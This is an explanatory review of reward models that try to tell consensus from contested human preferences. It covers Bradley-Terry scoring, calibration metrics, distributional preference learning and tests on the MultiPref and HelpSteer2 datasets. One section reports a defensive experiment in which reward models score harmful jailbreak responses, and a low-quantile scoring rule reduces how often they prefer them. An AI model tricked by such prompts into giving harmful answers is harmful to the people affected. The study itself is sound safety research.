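# Reward models that separate consensus from contested preferences: dual-signal and multi-headed designs

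## Reward models, split votes and the meaning of calibration

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on the preferences of people, or of other models, and then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models exist because human judgment is slow and costly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered it prohibitively expensive for a person to supply the reward directly over hundreds or thousands of hours of training, so they fitted a model to people's comparisons of short video clips and used its output as the reward.

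People often disagree about which of two responses is better, but the standard reward model gives each response a single number, which conveys little of that disagreement. A response that nine in ten raters prefer can end up with much the same advantage as one that six in ten prefer, and a question on which people hold firmly opposite views can get the same scores as one that nobody cares about. Several research groups have therefore built reward models with more than one output, such as a second number for how much raters disagree. Whether the extra outputs help depends on what a single score already captures and on what "calibrated" means for a score.

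### From votes to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two candidate responses, A and B, which raters compare. When several raters judge the same pair, A's vote share is the fraction who prefer A. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as a language model (the backbone) with a small output layer (the head) added on top. The head converts the backbone's internal state at the end of the response into a single score, r.

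The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, and r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of one half. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. With m for the margin and v for the weight that the label puts on A, the loss for one pair is

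loss = −v · log σ(m) − (1 − v) · log(1 − σ(m))

A hard label records only the majority's choice, so v is 1 or 0, while a soft label records the vote share, so v can be 0.6. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when σ(m) = v, or m = log(v / (1 − v)). This margin is 2.20 when 9 in 10 raters prefer A and 0.41 when 6 in 10 do, but a hard label is 1 in both cases. The table shows the loss for a pair on which 6 in 10 raters prefer A.

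| Margin | Predicted probability of A | Loss with hard label (1) | Loss with soft label (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and no finite margin minimizes it, whereas with the soft label the loss is lowest when the model predicts the actual vote share of 0.60. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of hard labels, using shares of 0.51 and 0.99, which both receive the same label.

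In practice the effect is milder than the table suggests. A network cannot set each margin separately, because similar pairs share its parameters, and developers commonly make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The information about how raters split is lost in the majority vote, not in the loss formula. If a developer enters ten votes as ten separate training examples, their losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss. Even one rater per pair gives a noisy target that is right on average across many similar pairs.

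Developers then use the reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to add to a new training set (rejection sampling). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) concludes that a reward model for this purpose only needs to rank responses correctly and can distort the scores in any way that preserves the ranking. A response with bare majority support therefore beats its rival as surely as one with near-unanimous support.

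In reinforcement learning, the size of the margin does matter. The language model learns to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point that is scaled by a coefficient β. At the mathematical optimum, which Hahami and colleagues restate, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescales. The odds of A against B therefore change by a factor of e^(m/β), where m is the margin. With β at 1, the margins of 2.20 and 0.41 give factors of 9 and 1.5, the same as the odds among the raters. With β at 0.1, the factors are about 3.5 billion and 58. Two responses that began equally likely would then end at 98% to 2%, even though only six in ten votes favored the first and the reward model had the vote share exactly right. Real training runs may not reach the optimum, but training pushes the model toward it.

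Current training recipes use automatic checks of answers as rewards, for instance in mathematics, in addition to preference scores. According to the textbook, the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 still ends with a stage that combines such checks with reward models for general preferences.

### Indifferent raters and opposed raters

Ten raters comparing two wordings of the same bus timetable might split 5 to 5 because none of them cares which one they get and each picks more or less at random. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real dataset in which one answer to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet rejects physical discipline and the other lists some methods. Ten raters might also split 5 to 5 on these answers because five strongly want the refusal and five strongly want the list.

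Both pairs have a vote share of 0.5, which calls for a margin of zero, so a reward model that gives equal scores within each pair is perfectly calibrated to the vote share. But the scores do not show that the pet question is a contested item, one on which raters hold opposed preferences, while raters are indifferent between the timetables. (A consensus item is a pair on which nearly all raters would agree, and a large margin is appropriate there.) The difference matters to anyone acting on the score because either answer about the pet will strongly displease half the audience, while either timetable is acceptable. For contested items, a developer may prefer to set a fixed policy or have the assistant ask what the user needs.

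Suppose each rater has a personal margin. If every rater of the timetable has a margin of 0, each picks A with probability 0.5. If five raters of the pet question have a margin of +4 and the other five have −4, they pick A with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Both groups average 0.5, because averaging removes the difference in how widely their personal margins vary. Asking the same people twice would reveal that difference, because a rater with a margin of 0 repeats the earlier choice half the time, while a rater with a margin of +4 or −4 repeats it about 96% of the time.

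The Bradley-Terry model has no parameter for this spread. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that every response has a fixed underlying value, that each rater adds a personal bias, and that the differences between these biases follow a standard logistic distribution for every prompt. The spread is therefore the same for timetables as for pets. If the spread can vary, the vote share alone no longer determines the average advantage. A share of 6 in 10 fits equally well with an average advantage of 0.41 and a spread of 1, or an average advantage of 4.1 and a spread of 10.

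The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences among differing raters, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Dataset builders more often ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging only if raters disagree about which response is better and at least some of them express more than a slight preference. Over 30% of the pairs in their two datasets meet this test. A tie option helps only if the training target keeps ties distinct from split votes. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good but encoded that answer as half a vote for each, the same target that a 5 to 5 split between opposed raters produces. They dropped pairs that people could not compare.

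### Four measures and what they measure

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a weather forecast, where it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a reward model, the frequency of most interest is the vote share. If the model predicts a 0.7 probability that response A is preferred, seven in ten raters should prefer A.

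The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and, for each bin, finds the gap between the average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. Say a reward model predicts the winner of 100 pairs. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right (80%). On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

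Errors inside a bin can cancel. If the model predicts 0.7 for every pair in a bin, while the vote share is 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.5 for the rest, the vote shares average 0.7. The bin then shows no error, even though the model gives near-consensus pairs and evenly split pairs the same score.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and lower is better. If a model predicts a 0.9 probability that a rater will pick A, it scores 0.01 for each rater who does and 0.81 for each who picks B. If six raters in ten pick A, the average is 0.33. A prediction of 0.6 would have scored 0.24. No prediction scores better than the actual vote share, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. An evaluator can also compare the prediction with the vote share directly, which gives (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, the difference between 0.33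 and 0.24. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, uses this second version, summed over the possible answers, and splits it into parts that include calibration and resolution. Resolution is the degree to which the model's predictions separate items that divide people differently. A model that attaches the same uncertainty to every item has a resolution of about zero, however well calibrated it is on average.

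Cross-entropy is the training loss from the table above, computed on pairs the model has not seen. For a vote share of 0.6, it is 0.67 when the model predicts 0.6 and 0.98 when it predicts 0.9. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) splits cross-entropy into the entropy of the votes, which depends only on the raters and which no model can remove, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction lies from the votes. In the example, the entropy is 0.67 and the overconfident prediction adds 0.31. Cross-entropy penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. It grows without limit as a prediction nears certainty while some raters still dissent, whereas the Brier score's squared difference never exceeds 1.

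AUROC measures detection. If a model's output is meant to flag contested items, AUROC is the probability that a random contested item gets a higher value than a random uncontested one, and chance is 0.5. Suppose two contested items have values of 0.9 and 0.4, and three uncontested items have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The contested item has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Dividing all five values by 100 would leave their order and the AUROC unchanged, although the new values would be far too low as probabilities. AUROC therefore measures ranking, not calibration. A higher AUROC is evidence that a model finds contested items, but checking whether its probabilities match vote shares requires a separate test.

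### Calibration against the majority

Computing ECE requires a correct answer for each item, and evaluators commonly use the majority's choice. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes ECE misleading wherever people really do disagree. The paper studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli gives a typical split for this task, in which 62 of 100 raters choose "follows", 25 "neither" and 13 "contradicts". A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13 matches the human distribution exactly. But on 100 items with this split, the majority label is always "follows", so the model is scored as correct every time with a confidence of only 0.62. Its ECE is therefore 0.38, which counts as underconfidence, and it would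 have to output 1.0 for "follows" to bring the error down to zero.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per item. They compared an oracle that outputs the recorded vote shares with RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25 and RoBERTa had one of 0.14, so the oracle scored worse even though its predictions were perfect. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to flatten or sharpen its probabilities. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It got fewer items badly wrong, but also fewer exactly right. Kohli later found the same reversal between training methods. A model trained on majority labels had the lower ECE, while one trained on vote shares had the lower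 error against the human distribution.

As a remedy, Baan and colleagues propose comparing predictions with votes item by item. For a preference pair, their strictest measure reduces to the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the vote share, so a prediction of 0.62 and a share of 62% give zero. The measure needs many votes per item, as they acknowledge. On an evenly divided item, the observed share has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 raters. With four raters, the number in one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues study, the standard error is 0.25, so much of the measured difference on a single pair is due to chance in who voted, and averages over many pairs are more reliable.

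Calibration can still be useful for reward models, and it is distinct from accuracy. Thies and colleagues found that the two correlate strongly but imperfectly across the reward models in a popular benchmark. However, readers can learn little about split votes from a reported calibration error unless they know whether the evaluators compared the predictions with majority labels, individual votes or vote shares.

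### Why votes split, and what the model does not know

Even an accurate vote share doesn't explain why people split. For contested items, opposed preferences are the most important reason. Zhang and colleagues sampled and read disagreements from two datasets and found that verbosity was the most frequent cause, present in 38% of cases in one and 44% in the other. In a typical pair, one response takes 356 words and the other 53 to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and raters can prefer either without making a mistake.

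Careless or unstable answers also split votes. In a study of personalised chatbots, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 stored comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fair share of the votes in a narrow split would change on another day. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) connect such results with decades of survey research on people who answer questions they have no opinion on. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for careless answers from the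 start by assuming that a person responds at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and applies the same rate of carelessness to every pair.

Raters can also disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt. Raters who disagree about these responses may want the same thing but have read the request differently. Instructions to raters can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking the same raters again does not reveal this difference in interpretation, since each will answer consistently.

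When raters disagree because their preferences are opposed, the model needs to represent those preferences. When they disagree because some answered carelessly, the data needs to be better, and when the question was ambiguous, it needs to be clearer. Votes alone don't show which cause applies, so an output trained on raw disagreement will learn a mixture of all three. Some researchers look for additional evidence in how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed raters' mouse movements and found that re-reading was associated with agreement, and longer, looping paths through the text with disagreement. These associations are still well short of a method for sorting votes by cause.

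A reward model can also be uncertain because it has not learned the answer. Suppose that every rater would prefer A, but the prompt concerns a subject absent from the training data and the model predicts 0.5. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects. A settled division of opinion is an obvious example, because a thousand more raters would only measure the split more precisely. Unstable answers do not fit neatly into either category, since more votes of the same kind will not remove the instability but more careful raters might. A prediction of 0.5 can arise from any of these, and confusing them causes practical problems. The pessimistic training methods that Hahami and colleagues analyse lower the reward where the model is uncertain, to stop a language model from exploiting the reward model's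 errors. If the uncertainty estimate reflects disagreement among people, these methods also lower the reward for responses that are merely controversial.

Designs with more than one output differ in which of these quantities they are meant to represent. Some give each response a mean and a variance, or a whole distribution of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as the special case of such a model in which the score difference follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one. Others use several reward functions, either as an ensemble whose spread represents model uncertainty or as a set whose members represent different views among raters. Still others have attribute heads that each score one quality, such as correctness or verbosity. "Dual-signal reward model", which is not an established technical term, describes any design with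 one output for expected preference and another for how much raters disagree. Researchers are more likely to call such a model distributional or probabilistic.

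## Distributional preference learning: a mean and a variance for each response

*Distributional Preference Learning* by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced reward models for language-model training that give each response a mean and a variance. The paper proves a result about how a single score combines conflicting votes, and proposes replacing that score with a distribution.

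### Hidden context

Both the proof and the proposal rely on what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The clearest example is the rater's identity, since developers usually pool votes anonymously. Other examples are the date of the judgment, the instructions the rater was following and a momentary lapse of attention.

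The paper's opening example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on the users' votes teaches the assistant to leave the grant out. Most users get slightly better answers, while low-income students lose information they depend on. The votes record which answer a user preferred, but not the user's income or how much the answer mattered to them.

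The utility u(a, z) measures how good response a is under hidden context z. If z stands for the rater, u(a, z) is how much that rater values the response. Each rater picks the response with the higher utility, so A's vote share is the fraction of raters for whom u(A, z) exceeds u(B, z). The reward model takes a as input but not z, so it must give a the same score for every z.

### Why a single score follows the Borda count

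Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the score learned in ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, rather than by average utility. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative.

The reason lies in the training loss. At its minimum, no change to any one score can lower the loss further, which requires that for every response A

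Σ σ(r_A − r_B) = Σ P(A over B)

where both sums run over all the alternatives B. The scores therefore have to reproduce each response's average win rate, but not its vote share in any particular pair. A higher average win rate requires a higher score, so the two rankings agree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo and count Bradley and Terry among those who rediscovered it.

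An appendix to the 2023 paper works through a case with three responses.

| Response | Utility to raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. A also has the highest average utility, but B gets the highest Borda count because it beats C by a much wider margin. The Borda counts treat a response's comparison with itself as half a win.

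The scores in this example are also poorly calibrated. Solving the equation above gives about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that 46% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. Soft labels do not fix the error, because the calculation already uses the exact vote shares. No three scores can fit all three shares under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, under mild conditions on the shape of that variation. This condition is close to the Bradley-Terry assumption of a constant spread, and it fails when some responses are more divisive than others. No algorithm can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. Response B could be worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1, or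 it could be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. The vote is 50–50 in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the comparisons whether B is better or worse than A on average.

Whether the Borda ranking is bad depends on what the developer wants. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favors broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, which critics say rewards blandness. Ranking by average utility would serve the low-income students better, but it would also give great weight to any minority with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants B to win can lower A's average by voting for C over A, even though they prefer A to C.

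The proof assumes known vote shares for every pair, equal sampling of pairs and a freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models compute all scores with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that, when only a linear head is trained on a fixed backbone, this sharing can lead the model to rank a response below one that every rater considers worse. They also point out that many developers reduce votes to majority labels before training, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of majority contests won. The Copeland rule would put A first in the example above.

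### A distribution in place of a score

Distributional preference learning (DPL) keeps the backbone and changes the head. The mean-and-variance version has two outputs. One is the mean μ, and a smooth function turns the other into a standard deviation σ that is always positive. (This σ is a spread, not the logistic function.) Together they define a normal distribution of utilities for the response. To get the probability that a rater prefers A to B, the model imagines drawing one utility from each distribution and asks how often A's is higher:

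P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function used in Bradley-Terry. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the denominator is 0.71 and the probability is 92%. If the means stay the same but both standard deviations are 2, the denominator is 2.83 and the probability falls to 64%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice.

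When two responses have equal means, the formula gives 50% whatever their spreads, so an evenly split pair alone gives no information about spread. That information comes from comparisons with many other responses. In the three-response example, B beats C with 90% of the vote, so their means must be far apart relative to their spreads. But A gets the same 60% against each of them, which a wide spread for A can explain. With means of 6, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C, and standard deviations of 20, 0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives 60% for A over B, 62% for A over C and 90% for B over C. The single scores gave 46%, 74% and 76%. In this case, adding a variance brings the predictions close to the votes and ranks A first.

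However, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten would give the same probabilities, so votes alone do not determine the size of the variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tackles this problem with additional labels.

The model also simplifies by drawing the two utilities independently, although in reality one rater judges both responses. Suppose half the raters value two versions of a divisive answer at 10 and 9, and the other half value them at 0 and −1. Everyone prefers the first version, so this is a consensus item. But each version has a standard deviation of 5, so the formula predicts a vote share of only 56% for the first. To fit the unanimous vote, the model would have to report much less spread than the raters really have.

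The categorical version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1, which a softmax computes from the head's ten outputs. To find the probability that response A is preferred to response B, the model adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which A's utility is higher, counting ties as half. Each distribution can put half its probability at the top of the scale and half at the bottom, which no single normal distribution can do. Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spread-out distributions to stabilize training, so some of the spread comes from the training method and not from the raters.

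Later evidence suggests that the shape of the distribution matters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings in a dataset with several raters per response often form clusters or split into opposing camps. Its model's distributions were closer to the human ones than a normal distribution was, with a Wasserstein distance (how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other) of 0.80 compared with 1.03. The comparison used one normal distribution for the whole dataset, so it does not show how well a separate one for each response would fit.

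### Detecting hidden context

In a conference talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment* (2023), Hadfield-Menell described detection as the main use of the method. A high variance tells developers where to look more closely at their data. For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the variance with a measure borrowed from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

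If the predicted means have a variance of 3 across responses and the predicted variances average 1, r² is 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the model's estimate of the share of variation due to hidden context. It is meant to represent aleatoric, not epistemic, uncertainty.

The first test of the method used artificial data, with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upward, the utility is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average still equals the number. The alternative at 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9 but a Borda count of only 0.5, the same as the alternative at 0.4. The single-score model's scores followed the Borda count, peaking just below 0.8 and then dropping. Both DPL versions correctly estimated high variance above 0.8.

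For a test on language, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A model trained on the merged data does not receive the criterion, so the criterion is hidden context. In the original data, however, the prompts revealed the criterion, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were meant to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time.

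The reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, which is good evidence that the method can detect conflicting criteria that are not identified in the data. The absolute values are less informative, because 0.53 came from the mixture in the mean-and-variance version but from harmlessness labels alone in the categorical version. A developer with one dataset and no comparison could not tell from r² whether hidden context was a problem.

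### Scoring a response by its low end

A developer can act on the variance by scoring each response by a low quantile of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 0.01 quantile, the value that a draw from the distribution falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The refusal scores higher on the quantile despite its lower mean, at −0.16 compared with −1.49.

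They applied this rule to jailbreaks, prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, often by pitting its training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. They took 187 pairs of ChatGPT and Claude responses from earlier work on such prompts, each pair with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of ordinary test pairs in which the model prefers the response that human raters found more helpful.

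| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
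| Categorical, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The quantile rule, rather than learning a distribution by itself, reduced the jailbreak rate. When scored by their means, both DPL models preferred the harmful response more often than the single-score model did. Under the quantile rule, the categorical model failed on 25 pairs and the mean-and-variance model on 38, compared with 47 for the single-score model. The nine-pair difference for the mean-and-variance model is weak evidence of an improvement. With the rule applied, both DPL models were also about two points less accurate on helpfulness than the single-score model.

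The quantile rule can penalize the wrong responses. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80% of students and +20 to the other 20%. The mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 8.4, so the 0.01 quantile of the matching normal distribution is about −16, even though no student loses more than 1. The large benefit to a minority widens the normal distribution in both directions, so the response is scored as if it were dangerous. A categorical model that learned the true distribution would put the quantile at −1. More generally, using a low quantile favors responses that nobody strongly dislikes, which is more appropriate for preventing jailbreaks than for questions of taste or politics.

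The study compared scores for existing responses but did not use those scores to train a language model. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained one with a different distributional reward model, which learns from absolute ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. The training reward gave extra weight to the low end of each distribution, and the resulting language model produced fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on a single score.

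### What the variance stands for

Hidden context covers both opposed preferences and careless answers, so a high variance does not by itself identify a contested item. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that little can be learned about the cause of a disagreement from the votes on a pair when raters are anonymous and have to choose a side. A 50–50 split could come from raters who all answer at random, two firmly opposed camps, or raters who would all have declined to choose. Asking the same raters again would separate random answers from opposed camps, and an option to abstain would identify raters who would rather not choose. DPL uses neither kind of data. It infers spread by assuming a particular form for the distributions and comparing results across pairs, and a response that raters find hard to judge can get a high variance just as one that divides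 them can.

The 2023 experiment could not reveal this weakness, because its disagreement came from merging two labelling criteria, not from several people judging the same pair. The researchers knew that a conflict existed and which criterion produced each label. They did not compare predicted probabilities with vote shares, so the results show that the variance responds to one strong, artificial conflict, but not that DPL is better calibrated than a single score. The evidence is also old, since Siththaranjan and colleagues released the paper in December 2023 and used reward models and jailbreaks from that year. Zhang and colleagues later tested a mean-and-variance model of this kind on pairs with several human votes each, and it performed worse than one trained with their own method.

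## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: single scores and distributional outputs tested on split votes

The 2023 experiment on distributional preference learning created disagreement by merging two sets of labels. Zhang and colleagues instead used response pairs that several people had judged independently, and tested whether reward models could distinguish split votes from clear ones. Models that output a single score could not, and those with a second output did somewhat better but were still unreliable.

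### Two datasets with the individual votes

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four raters. Each rater either calls a tie or picks the better response and marks it as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They rate the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two directly, and Zhang and colleagues turn the difference between a rater's two ratings into a preference. A difference of 1 counts as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. Most prompts in both datasets come from real conversations with chatbots.

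Earlier releases of both datasets contained only the combined label for each pair. The HelpSteer2 release also left out pairs with high disagreement, keeping about 10,000, so anyone using it trained reward models without the most contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual votes, including those on the omitted pairs.

By their definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Their stricter category, in which some raters significantly prefer one response and others significantly prefer the other, is closer to what a contested item is supposed to be. It covers 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, so MultiPref has more disagreement overall but less of the strong kind. Agreement between raters is low in both, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On this measure, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and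 large disagreements count for more than small ones.

With so few raters, the label "diverging" is noisy. If 80% of all possible raters would prefer A (ignoring ties and preference strength), four random raters will include at least one dissenter 59% of the time. If the population is evenly divided, four raters will still be unanimous one time in eight. Some near-consensus pairs are therefore labeled diverging and some contested pairs are labeled clear, which limits how well any detector can score against these labels.

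### What the raters disagreed about

To find out why votes split, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them then labeled the causes of 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

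| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
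| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Raters split over two explanations of "Schrödinger's cat" for a user who had overheard the term. The responses assumed different amounts of physics, so which one is better depends on how much physics the reader knows. Another user asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the choice between the two nonsense poems is a matter of taste. Disagreements over refusals are more serious. When a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response declined and the other answered enthusiastically. Raters also split over how to decline, for example between a response that corrects a prejudiced assumption in the question and one that apologizes first.

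More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not rater error. They are probably right about the broad pattern, but they can't establish this for each pair because they inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a stylistic explanation even when one careless vote caused the split. Errors appear in about a quarter of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs, where a more careful rater might have resolved the disagreement.

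### How a single score treats a split vote

Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of single-score model, Bradley-Terry and regression, on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The regression model learns to predict a response's 1-to-5 rating by minimizing the squared error, and they could train it only on HelpSteer2. They trained one version of each kind on combined labels and another on every individual vote, then tested them on 500 pairs held out from each dataset.

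They then measured how strongly each model favored the response it scored higher. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave that response an average probability of 0.79. On pairs that most raters called a tie, it still gave 0.66. The regression model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on high-agreement pairs and by 0.86 on ties. The difference was 1.22 on diverging pairs and rose to 1.34 in the stricter category, where raters were strongly opposed. A plausible reason for the rise is that responses that divide people sharply tend to be very different from each other, such as a refusal and a full answer, and the model has learned to score very different responses far apart.

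These averages need careful interpretation because a measure of how far a model favors its own choice can never show perfect indifference. If a model's margins on tied pairs were scattered randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its favored response would still average about 0.67, close to the Bradley-Terry model's 0.66. But random scatter cannot explain why the regression model's scores were further apart on strongly opposed pairs than on ties.

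Training on every vote is equivalent to training on soft labels, so it should help in principle, but it made the Bradley-Terry model less confident everywhere. The probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on high-agreement MultiPref pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues report that the models still treated diverging pairs much like high-agreement ones. Across all votes, the model picks the preferred response 65% of the time, and its input doesn't show which pairs will have no dissenter, so its confidence of 0.67 on those pairs may look lower than it should. The model may be fairly well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution.

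Using a larger model does not seem to solve the problem. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 is a Bradley-Terry model more than three times as large, and it ranked among the best of 2024. It gave its preferred response a probability of 0.84 on high-agreement MultiPref pairs and 0.76 on ties.

### A variance fitted to ties and strong preferences

The first remedy Zhang and colleagues propose has the same two outputs per response as the earlier mean-and-variance model. It learns how often raters reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference, rather than only which response won.

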